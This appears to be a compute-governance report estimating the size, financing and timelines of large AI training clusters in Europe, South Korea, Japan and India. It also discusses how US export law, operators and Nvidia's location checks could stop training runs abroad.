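Nscale's largest European commitment is at Sines, Portugal. The Next Web (2026) reports that it has promised Microsoft more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs there. At 8.8 H100e each, they would provide about 580,000 H100e, as much as the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, and draw roughly 200 MW. A single developer using all of them could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 33 days and a 10^28 FLOP run in about 11 months. Plans for the host campus allow for up to 1.2 GW, according to the Japanese bank MUFG.

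Nscale also wants to build up to 1 GW at Hemnes, in northern Norway. Valle reports that the grid queue there is already full, so the project depends on other applicants dropping out.

A smaller Norwegian site, at Glomfjord, is for ByteDance. It is six months late, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips*. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) attributes the delay to a transformer fire, cooling-system leaks, restrictions by local authorities and slow construction. Nscale's *Infrastructure for advanced intelligence* lists the site at 30 MW, expandable to 60 MW. At 30 MW, it could run Blackwells equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, roughly 50 times the level at which the new US remote-access rule requires a licence for a Chinese customer.

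All these plans depend on Nscale, a young company. It took its current name in May 2024 and lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). At the end of August, 25,000 of the 461,000 chips it had installed or contracted to supply were in service. By mid-November, the number in service had doubled to 50,000, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026).

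Doubling in two and a half months shows that Nscale can install chips quickly once it has a finished building, but paying for the rest is harder. Its largest single commitment, up to $44.6 billion of computing for Anthropic in West Virginia, had no committed financing when Nscale applied to list its shares. That project will compete with the European ones for investors' money and possibly for chips.

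### France

France's plans are the largest in Europe. The table gives the main ones as the companies announced them.

| Project | Planned size | Money announced | First capacity expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | 13,800 GB300s, 44 MW | $830 million in debt | Mid-2026 |
| Fouju campus | 1.4 GW | €8.5 billion for the first phase | 2028 |
| Fluidstack | 1 GW by 2028 | €10 billion for the first phase | 2026 |

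Mistral's site is the most concrete, because lenders have financed a specific number of chips. Mistral announced its own computing service in June 2025, with 18,000 Blackwells in a data centre south of Paris. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 GB300s for the site. These chips amount to about 34,500 H100e and could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in just over nine months. Mistral has also announced a €1.2 billion data centre in Sweden, due to open in 2027.

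The Fouju campus, south-east of Paris, is a joint project of Abu Dhabi's MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. When they announced it in May 2025, they planned to start building in the second half of 2026. If the planned 1.4 GW is the total power and cooling adds 30% to the IT power, the finished campus could support about 1.4 million H100e with Blackwells, enough to complete a 10^28 FLOP run in 143 days, or 3.1 million with Rubins, enough to complete it in 63 days. No other announced campus in Europe has both that much power and a European AI developer among its founders. But the €8.5 billion for the first phase would pay for only about 260 MW at Epoch AI's usual cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so most of the campus still needs funding.

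Fluidstack, a neocloud founded in Britain, agreed its project with the French government in February 2025. Hess and Sieker list the project at 500,000 H100e in 2026 and 1 GW in 2028, with Mistral as the customer. They place the campus at Bruyères-le-Châtel, where Fluidstack is also Mistral's partner on the 44 MW site, so they may have mixed up the two projects. With Blackwells, 500,000 H100e would need about 400 MW, nine times the power of Mistral's site. Fluidstack has since taken on Anthropic's planned $50 billion of data centres in the United States, which gives it less reason to hurry in France.

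A fourth company, Sesterce, has even larger plans. Hess and Sieker list 200,000 H100e for southern France in 2027, and two sites in eastern France that would each have 250,000 in 2028 and 500,000 in 2030. They warn that many of the projects in their table are only announcements. Sesterce also plans to rent its computing capacity to many customers at once.

Nuclear power makes these plans more feasible than most. It supplies about two-thirds of France's electricity, and in 2024 the country exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. A gigawatt data centre uses about 9 terawatt-hours a year, so France could run several on power it now sells abroad. The reactors also produce power at night and in still weather, which suits a cluster that must run continuously for months. But a site cannot use the surplus until the grid operator connects it. To shorten that step, the French state utility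 EDF has offered developers land with existing grid connections next to its power stations.

### The United Kingdom

British plans have suffered the clearest setbacks, and the government's programme is modest. In January 2025 it set a target of expanding its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and in June it added £1 billion. Twenty times Isambard-AI is about 109,000 H100e. At Epoch AI's usual cost, £1 billion would buy about 43,000 H100e of Blackwells or nearly 100,000 of Rubins, so the target is roughly affordable only with the newest chips. Even then, a 10^27 FLOP run would take six months if all the chips were in one cluster, and the government plans several machines.

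The government relies on private companies for anything larger. It has designated AI Growth Zones, where it promises faster planning permission and grid connections. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, and later ones include the North East of England, north and south Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland. The zones provide land and power but no chips, so their effect depends on whether cloud companies and their customers stay committed.

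Two of the best-known private projects have lost their main customer or been put on hold:

- **Loughton, Essex.** Nscale and Microsoft announced in September 2025 that they would build the country's largest AI supercomputer here. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* gives the plan as 23,000 GB300s, or about 57,500 H100e, opening in the fourth quarter of 2026. The site could not get enough power from the grid, and Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, reports that it will be years late. Microsoft withdrew in October, according to Røise (2026), in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*.
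- **Stargate UK.** OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia planned to start with up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and possibly expand to 31,000. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation.

Neither Loughton nor Stargate UK would have changed the overall assessment much. Loughton as planned would have needed about 11 months for a 10^27 FLOP training run. Stargate UK would have needed more than eight months, even if all 31,000 of its chips were GB300s on one network.

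Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton matters more as a sign of what customers will tolerate. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to the missing power supply. Microsoft also declined an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas, so it may simply want less from Nscale. But it has not left Narvik, where hydropower is cheap. In a survey cited by MUFG, two-thirds of European data centre operators call access to power their biggest challenge. Grid queues are pushing new projects from London, Frankfurt and Amsterdam towards the Nordic countries and southern Europe.

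### The EU's factories and gigafactories

The European Commission's plan, published in April 2025, has two levels. One consists of 19 "AI factories", mostly upgrades to existing public supercomputers, with up to 25,000 H100e each. Small companies, start-ups and researchers can use them to develop and test AI systems. Together the factories could have 475,000 H100e, but a single one would need more than two years to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run.

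The five gigafactories are meant for training and running frontier models. Hess and Sieker define a gigafactory as a site with at least 100,000 H100e, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 195 days. The Commission has also described the target as about 100,000 of the most advanced chips. If those were Blackwells, the site would have about 250,000 H100e and could complete the same run in 78 days. With Rubins, it would have 880,000 H100e and could complete the run in 22 days, or a 10^28 FLOP run in just over seven months.

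The budget better matches sites with 100,000 of the newest chips each. A €20 billion fund is supposed to cover about a third of the capital cost, which implies a total of €60 billion, or €12 billion per site. At Epoch AI's usual cost, €12 billion pays for roughly 370 MW. A site with 100,000 Rubin chips needs about 310 MW, while one with Blackwell chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need only 80 MW. The gigafactories could therefore be several times more capable than the study's minimum, provided private investors supply the other two-thirds.

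In an early consultation in June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The member states changed the law in January 2026 to allow the subsidies, but none of the five sites is running. The EU can pay up to 17% of a site's computing costs, and participating governments must contribute at least as much. Consortia of companies have to raise the rest, so a bid needs a willing government and private investors who expect customers.

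Hess and Sieker think the plan neglects customers. They argue that the Commission treats a shortage of chips as Europe's main problem and assumes that developers will appear once the chips are there. In the United States, large clusters usually have a main customer before they open, because a lab either builds its own or signs a long lease. By October 2025, 36 models worldwide had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and American companies had developed 28 of them. Only two were European, both from Mistral. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google and would stop with the other leading US labs.

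Hess and Sieker recommend that gigafactories serve many smaller customers instead, such as start-ups, carmakers and hospitals. To compete with neoclouds, which are often cheaper, the gigafactories would have to offer software, training and support as well as chips. Hess and Sieker acknowledge that sites run this way would probably no longer be built for frontier training. They also want the Commission to judge bids partly on named customers and firm commitments.

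Demand for AI computing has grown very quickly since the study appeared, so empty gigafactories look less likely than they did in 2025. But most of that growth has come from running models for users, and it does not create another European developer able to use 100,000 chips for one training run. A site built for many customers could still be useful in an emergency if its owners paid at the start for a fast network connecting all the chips.

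### Could Mistral fill a cluster for a 10^27 FLOP run?

The table compares European clusters using 8-bit training at 30% utilisation, with each cluster working on one model.

| Cluster | Status | H100e | Days for 5 × 10^26 | Days for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Norway | Running | 51,000 | 191 | 382 |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | Due mid-2026 | 34,500 | 283 | 565 |
| Narvik, with 30,000 Rubins | Probably 2027 | 265,000 | 37 | 74 |
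| Sines, with 66,000 Rubins | Planned | 583,000 | 17 | 33 |
| Gigafactory, study's minimum | Planned | 100,000 | 97 | 195 |
| Gigafactory, 100,000 Rubins | Planned | 884,000 | 11 | 22 |

Mistral's own site is less than a fifth of the size needed to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days. To finish in that time, Mistral would have to rent capacity at a site like Narvik or take over most of a gigafactory.

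Mistral could afford a single training run. A run takes about 470 million H100e-hours, which would cost roughly $940 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. That is about half of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised from investors in September 2025.

The experiments leading up to the final training run would cost much more than the run itself. If Mistral divided its research computing as MiniMax did, with 22.6% going to final runs, it would need a budget of about $4 billion. With OpenAI's 2024 share of 9.6%, it would need nearly $10 billion. Mistral could save some of this money by copying published methods, but it would still need several times what it raised in 2025.

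Mistral could therefore fill such a cluster for a few months, particularly if a government paid, but its own research probably could not fill one all year. Serving users could take up some of the remaining capacity. A 10^27 FLOP run would also be a large technical step for the company, because it could be up to 100 times larger than the run for either of its two models in the study's count, which each used more than 10^25 FLOP.

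## National and private compute in Japan, South Korea and India

South Korea is the closest of these three countries to hosting a 10^27 FLOP training run, and could probably do so in 2028. Sites announced in Japan and India would have enough power for such a run earlier, but the plans include much less detail about the chips. All three governments also pay for AI chips that universities, start-ups and companies share. These chips are useful for research, but they are spread across too many projects and locations to train one frontier model.

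### South Korea's 260,000 chips

In October 2025 Nvidia promised to supply South Korea with 260,000 AI chips. Samsung Electronics, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the government are each due to receive 50,000, and Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company, is due to receive 60,000, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026). If all the chips are Blackwells, they are equivalent to about 650,000 H100e, slightly more than the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia has.

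That many chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 30 days if they were all on one network, but they are divided among five buyers. Naver would need 129 days with its share, and each of the others would need 154, even if the buyer put all its chips in one place and used them for nothing else. Samsung wants its share mainly for designing and making chips, and Hyundai for cars and robots.

The clearest delivery figures are for the government's share. The government will buy 35,000 of its 50,000 chips directly and get the other 15,000 through a new national computing centre. By mid-November 2026 it had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s (52,500 H100e) and expected the rest by early 2027. "Secured" may include chips that have not arrived. It had assigned the equivalent of only about 8,750 B200s to users.

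The wider promise of 260,000 chips became less certain in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Elon Musk wrote that many of Huang's deals were handshakes and that Nvidia would lose some of them. The South Korean science ministry met Nvidia the day after the resignation and said the company still planned to supply all the chips. The ministry's statement is reassuring about Nvidia's intentions, but it does not show how many of the chips are under contract.

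### Why a pool of chips is not a training cluster

A national chip total is a poor guide to the scale of training. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* lists 7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s already assigned, together about 22,000 H100e, but they are spread across 215 projects, an average of 47 chips each.

Only 51.8% of the chips were in use in September. In November, Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung said that the 10,000 chips bought with the 2025 budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Both statements could be true if Ryu was counting all chips assigned to projects and the September figure included only chips running jobs, or if use rose between September and November.

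To use idle chips for a large training run, the government would have to take them back from their users, move them into one building with enough power and cooling for all of them, and connect them with a new network.

Mixing chip types also wastes capacity, because the chips in a run normally have to finish each step together. If each chip in the South Korean pool received the same amount of work, the B200s would spend most of their time waiting for the H200s. The whole pool would then be about as fast as 10,000 H100s, whereas the B200s alone would be as fast as nearly 20,000. Engineers can give slower chips less work or leave them out, but either way the pool provides less usable computing power than its total. Chips from different manufacturers are even harder to combine because they need different software.

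Even without these losses, the pool would take almost two and a half years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run at 30% utilisation.

### The national centre and the site at Ulsan

Construction of South Korea's National AI Computing Center began in August 2026 at Haenam, in the south-west. The government, a state-backed investment fund and a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, set up a company to build and run it (서, 2026, *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*). The plan is to install 15,000 advanced chips by 2028 and to offer some computing from an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027. Companies, universities and research institutes will be able to rent the chips at what the science ministry calls a reasonable price. One zone will test AI chips designed in South Korea.

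With 15,000 Blackwells, the centre would have 37,500 H100e and need 17 months for a 10^27 FLOP run. With the same number of Rubins, it would have about 132,000 H100e and need less than five months. The budget fits Rubins better. *'AI 고속도로' 깐다…삼성SDS 주도 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 착공* (박, 2026) gives a figure of 2.5 trillion won, or about $1.9 billion. At Epoch AI's usual cost per megawatt, that would pay for 49 MW, and 15,000 Rubins need about 47 MW. But the centre is meant to serve many users, so using it for a single five-month run would defeat its purpose.

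The largest project under way with a known customer is at Ulsan, an industrial city in the south-east. SK Telecom is building it with Amazon's cloud business and plans to open it in the second half of 2027 (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). It was still under construction when President Lee Jae Myung visited on 21 November (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan*).

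The Ulsan site's initial size is 100 MW. If that includes cooling, and cooling adds 30% to the IT power, it could hold about 92,000 H100e in Blackwells or 219,000 in Rubins. Amazon might prefer its own chips. At the density of its Trainium2 site in Indiana, the same power would support only about 61,000 H100e, although newer Trainiums would do better. SK and Amazon originally scheduled 41 MW for November 2027 and the full 100 MW or so for February 2029.

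SK now wants to expand Ulsan to 1 GW, and its chairman said in September that the planned capacity had reached almost 900 MW. The published cost of 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion) is enough to equip only about 140 MW, so it must either refer to the original project or exclude most of the chips.

### Gigawatt plans

Ulsan is part of a much larger national programme. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a $919 billion plan for 8.4 GW of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 GW by 2035. In the first phase, SK is responsible for 5 GW, the energy and retail group GS for 2.4 GW and Naver for 1 GW. Kan and colleagues identify three active sites with a combined planned capacity of 4.4 GW and consider the timetable aggressive but achievable.

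Published opening dates suggest that 2029 is too early. GS began work on its campus at Donghae, on the east coast, in late November 2026. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the first 100 MW are due in 2028 and that GS has not named its tenants or power supply. Samsung SDS plans another 60 MW at Gumi by the end of 2028, for manufacturing and robotics customers, according to Nam's *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (2026). The first 100 MW at Donghae, the Gumi site, Haenam and the first stage of Ulsan total about 300 MW. South Korea also has a shortage of construction workers for such buildings, which the president has promised to address.

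Two of the plans involve specific Nvidia hardware. Naver has signed up for 200 MW, which would be about 440,000 H100e if the chips are Rubins. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* that SK and Nvidia signed a letter of intent in July for a 2 GW data centre. With Rubins, that site would have about 4.4 million H100e and could complete a 10^28 FLOP run in six or seven weeks. But the letter does not oblige either company to build it, and Kan and colleagues expect much of South Korea's new capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI.

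OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK in October 2025 for projects in South Korea. Nearly a year later, Kim Kyoung-hoon, OpenAI's head in the country, said the work was taking longer than expected and that the kind of data centre the company needs had changed since it signed (안, 2026, *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*).

### The competition for a national model

South Korea's government also wants a model that domestic organisations can train and run without a foreign lab. In June 2025 it announced a contest in which teams receive chips, data and money for recruiting researchers. Roughly every six months, the government eliminates the weakest teams and gives their resources to the rest.

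Fifteen consortia entered and five began the first round. The government rented about 3,000 H100e for that round from two of the five, SK Telecom and Naver, and divided them among the other three. Using its 1,000 H100e for six months, each of those three teams could have done at most about 10^25 FLOP, or 1% of a 10^27 FLOP run. The programme's total budget is about $350 million, less than half the cost of renting chips for a single 10^27 FLOP run.

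The judges removed Naver after the first round because its model used image and audio components from Alibaba. In August 2026 LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced, and Motif Technologies, which had joined as a replacement, was eliminated. Only four points out of 40 separated first and last on the benchmarks, according to 안 (2026) in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"*. Kan and colleagues considered Motif the surprise success of the contest and thought it might now have to leave the country to find money and chips.

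The three remaining teams will get more B200s, and the ministry is discussing a new support system. But the contest gives them little reason to attempt a frontier-scale run. Before the August results, 정 (2026) expected both efficiency and size to count (*'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니*).

SK Telecom's first-round model, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, which *The Sovereign AI Imperative* calls the most of any language model by a South Korean organisation. It uses about 33 billion of them for each token and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. SK Telecom entered a successor, A.X K2, in the August round, alongside Motif 3, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 and Upstage's Solar Open 2, according to NewsTomato's *모티프, 독파모 2차 평가서 탈락…LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* (2026). Ten times A.X K1's training compute would still be only 2% of a 10^27 FLOP run.

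### What South Korea can get for its memory

SK Hynix and Samsung make roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainiums and Huawei's best chips all need it. HBM is in very short supply. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much as it can provide (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027, and SK Hynix has signed or is negotiating contracts for everything it will make through 2029.

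The shortage gives South Korean companies something to trade for chips and investment. SK's letter of intent with Nvidia covers memory and data centres. OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK also cover both and set a non-binding target equivalent to 900,000 memory wafers a month. In November Nvidia paid about $1 billion for 4.13% of Naver, its partner in a data centre business.

It is unclear who gains more from these deals. Kan and colleagues believe Nvidia probably obtained favourable HBM prices and large volumes for 2027, which would mean that SK Hynix's shareholders are partly paying for the country's data centres. They also note that the public announcement does not guarantee SK a specific number of chips. South Korea cannot yet replace Nvidia with domestic suppliers because its AI chip companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, are well behind in software and scale.

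If the United States cut off chips to foreign-owned clusters, South Korea could threaten to withhold memory in return, which neither Japan nor India could do on a similar scale. The threat would be serious for companies building new clusters, but carrying it out would not affect chips already in service, and Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their most valuable customers.

### Japan

Japan's government mainly subsidises private companies' chips. The economy ministry has committed 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) through 2030, according to Introl's *Japan AI Infrastructure*, and allocated $740 million of subsidies to six companies building AI computing capacity. It pays up to half of each investment. The largest grant, 50.1 billion yen, went to Sakura Internet, a cloud company expanding from 2,000 Nvidia chips to about 10,800 at Ishikari in Hokkaido. The 10,800 chips would provide between 11,000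 and 27,000 H100e, depending on how many are Blackwells.

The Japanese government's flagship machine is ABCI 3.0, near Tokyo, which researchers and companies can rent. It has 6,128 H200s and would take more than eight years to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run. SoftBank, the telecoms company, reported in July 2025 that it had over 10,000 Nvidia chips with a combined speed of 13.7 × 10^18 operations per second, which equals about 14,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The cluster that Tencent agreed to rent in Japan is larger than either, with 15,000 B200s, equivalent to 37,500 H100s.

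SoftBank's planned sites are much bigger. At Sakai, near Osaka, it bought part of a former Sharp display factory and planned to open a 150 MW data centre there in 2026. That is enough power for Blackwell chips equivalent to about 138,000 H100s, or Rubin chips equivalent to about 329,000. Its site at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido, was planned to start at 50 MW in the 2026 financial year and eventually exceed 300 MW, with a state subsidy of up to 30 billion yen. SoftBank intends to use the sites for its own models and to rent computing to others, so neither plan implies a single large training cluster.

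American cloud companies have promised to invest more in Japan than the government has given in chip subsidies. Amazon said in 2024 that it would invest 2.26 trillion yen, then about $15 billion, by 2027. That would pay for about 400 MW of AI data centres if Amazon spent it all on them, but the sum also covers ordinary cloud services.

A separate state programme, GENIAC, pays part of the computing costs of Japanese model developers. It supported the National Institute of Informatics' LLM-jp-3 172B, whose training on 2.1 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has built a larger model with about 460 billion parameters. Even if that model used every parameter for each token and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training would have taken less than 3% of 10^27 FLOP.

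### India

India has the largest shared pool of chips of the three countries. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion, had arranged access to some 38,000 chips by late 2025. In February 2026 the government promised another 20,000. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the state subsidises their use by start-ups, researchers and public bodies, which pay about 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour on average.

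If the average chip is about as fast as an H100, the original pool is equivalent to 38,000 H100s. In theory, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over eight months. But no developer could use the whole pool for one model, because more than a dozen companies supply the chips, which are a mix of Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google designs.

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, is a better guide to what the programme can support. The government chose it in 2025 to build a national model and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger model uses about 10 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A 10^27 FLOP training run would take the same 4,096 chips almost 13 years.

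Private companies are planning much larger clusters:

- Yotta, an Indian data centre company, announced in February 2026 that it would install 20,736 B300s near Delhi by August. They would be worth about 52,000 H100e, more than twice South Korea's assigned pool.
- Reliance, the energy and telecoms group, is building a campus at Jamnagar, beside its oil refinery in Gujarat. It said it would open more than 120 MW in the second half of 2026 and eventually expand to several gigawatts.
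- Google plans a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, as part of a $15 billion investment from 2026 to 2030. At Epoch AI's usual cost, that would equip about 400 MW.
- OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to become the first customer of the Tata group's new data centre business. It will start with 100 MW and has an option to expand to 1 GW.

Google and OpenAI would be the natural users of the last two sites, so during a voluntary stop neither site would host a frontier training run unless another developer took over the capacity.

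### Why South Korea is nearest

The table shows each site's capacity if its owner fills it with one connected cluster. Where a plan gives only the site's power, the lower H100e figure assumes Blackwell chips and the higher figure assumes Rubin chips, and both allow an extra 30% of power for cooling. The training run uses 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation.

| Site | Planned opening | H100e | Days for 5 × 10^26 | Days for 10^27 |
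|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta, near Delhi | August 2026 | 52,000 | 186 | 372 |
| SoftBank, Sakai (150 MW) | 2026 | 138,000–329,000 | 29–70 | 59–140 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar (120 MW) | Second half of 2026 | 110,000–263,000 | 37–87 | 73–175 |
| SK and Amazon, Ulsan (100 MW) | From second half of 2027 | 92,000–219,000 | 44–105 | 88–210 |
| National AI Computing Center, Haenam | 2028 | 37,500–132,000 | 73–257 | 146–514 |
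| GS, Donghae (first 100 MW) | 2028 | 92,000–219,000 | 44–105 | 88–210 |

South Korea has an advantage over Japan and India because its government and companies have chip allocations from Nvidia, several sites to put the chips in, and memory that Nvidia needs. At least one of those sites should be able to complete a 10^27 FLOP run within nine months in 2028, probably with Rubin chips. Sakai in Japan and Jamnagar in India would rank first by opening date and power alone, but a 150 MW building can stand partly empty for years or fill up with small customers' servers.

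Finishing the training run in 100 days would take about 90 MW of Rubin chips at one site, all used by one developer. On its original schedule, Ulsan would not have that much until early 2029. Japan could reach that level sooner if SoftBank bought enough chips to fill Sakai and reserved them for a single model. India could reach it if Reliance did the same at Jamnagar.

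## Who controls American-built clusters abroad

Several parties share control of a cluster abroad: a power supplier, a landlord, the owner of the chips, an operator, a tenant, Nvidia and at least two governments. Most of them could stop a training run, some within minutes. Starting one is much harder, because a run needs power, cooling, working machines and a developer with a model to train, all at once. The United States could therefore interrupt a run at Stargate UAE or Narvik quickly, but keeping those chips out of use for years would be harder.

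### Who can stop a run, and who can start one

The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a site already in service.

| Layer | Stargate UAE | Narvik | Effect on a run | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Emirati state-backed companies | Norwegian power and grid companies | Stop it | Minutes to days |
| Building | Khazna, owned by G42 | Nscale | Stop it by cutting cooling or barring staff | Minutes |
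| Chips | Probably G42 | Probably Nscale | Choose the next tenant | Weeks to months |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced | Probably Nscale and Microsoft | Stop it or lock users out | Minutes |
| Tenant's contract | OpenAI | Microsoft | Stop it, change the work or leave chips idle | Minutes |
| Software and spare parts | Nvidia and server makers | Nvidia and server makers | Wear the cluster down | Months to years |
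| Export permission | US Commerce Department | US Commerce Department | Block new chips and some transfers | Days |
| Government orders | UAE; US over OpenAI and Oracle | Norway; UK over Nscale; US over Microsoft | Compel the companies within reach | Hours to months |

Whoever cuts the power to a cluster has to keep it off to stop a training run for good. Batteries and diesel generators can keep the site running for a while, and an interrupted run can resume from its last saved copy once power returns.

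The landlord can act faster by stopping the cooling, because densely packed AI servers overheat and shut down within minutes without it. In Abu Dhabi, the landlord and the probable chip owner both answer to the UAE's national security adviser. The Emirati government could therefore take over the site by excluding OpenAI and Oracle, without nationalising anything.

Those two companies have the most immediate control because the operator holds the administrator passwords. The operator can end a job with one command and erase the software before leaving. A new operator would then have to gain control of the servers and network, install its own software, bring in training data and test the whole system, which would probably take weeks with the owner's help. G42 would still not have OpenAI's model or its training code.

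A tenant can also keep others from using chips by paying for them and leaving them idle. Spread over five years, Epoch AI's cost estimates come to $700 million a year for Narvik and $7.6 billion a year for the full Stargate UAE, before electricity and staff. Microsoft could easily afford the Narvik bill. OpenAI would struggle to pay the Stargate UAE bill if it were no longer training new models, so a long stop would probably require government money or a new tenant.

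### How far US law reaches

An American company has to obey US orders wherever it works. If the US government banned frontier training, Microsoft could not avoid the ban by moving a training run to Norway.

Export controls go further because they apply to the chip as well as the company. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology can fall under US controls wherever it is. The remote-access rule of November 2026 keeps this worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster. If G42 sold its chips to another company in Abu Dhabi, the sale could count as a regulated "in-country transfer", even though the chips never crossed a border.

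But export controls mostly govern who receives chips, not what their owners compute. The November rule is a partial exception because it requires a licence to serve Chinese companies, even if the chips' holder at that point had no part in the original sale. French or Emirati developers face no such limit and could use a lawfully exported cluster for a 10^28 FLOP run.

The finished model would face fewer restrictions than before. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, had created an export category for the weights of advanced models. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed that category.

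To stop training on foreign-owned machines, the US government would need a new rule, sanctions or the host's agreement. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze foreign property within US jurisdiction and ban transactions with its owners. The UAE would have a lot to lose because, according to The Straits Times, it agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for advanced chips.

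### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to most countries. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule was not formally repealed until the November rule.

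No worldwide system has replaced it. Whether a buyer needs a licence now depends on the destination country, where the buyer is headquartered and which customers it serves. Buyers in Norway generally don't need one, so Nscale can import chips for Narvik without a licence unless it serves Chinese companies there. In the Gulf, Humain still needs individual approvals, while G42 is exempt until April 2027.

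Commerce can change these arrangements quickly. The November rule took effect three days after the department filed it for public inspection, and in April 2025 a letter to Nvidia was enough to halt H20 exports to China. However, Commerce may not control the decision. According to the press release from BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the November rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

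### Licence terms, public and secret

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps individual licences confidential. When Commerce approved the GB300 sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it disclosed only that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

The most detailed published terms are for sales to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume of that chip sold for use in the United States. It also requires testing before export and "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures to screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". A similar screening term in the Gulf would help keep out forbidden customers, but it would not limit the size of a permitted customer's training run.

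Several terms that would matter in a stop remain secret. Nobody has published whether US officials may inspect G42's machines without notice, who may log in, or whether G42 would have to shut the chips down after a breach. The leases are private too, so outsiders do not know whether OpenAI or Microsoft could keep capacity it had stopped using, or how soon the owner could offer it to someone else.

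The US has publicly outlined one safeguard in the Gulf. When the American and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said American companies would operate the data centres. As long as that holds, G42 cannot easily use the machines it owns without American staff, and an Emirati takeover would have to begin by replacing those staff.

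### Checking where the chips are

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to install software that checks the location of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays. The requirement seems to target companies like Nscale.

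The delay works as a measure of distance because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may have been congested or the signal may have taken a long route.

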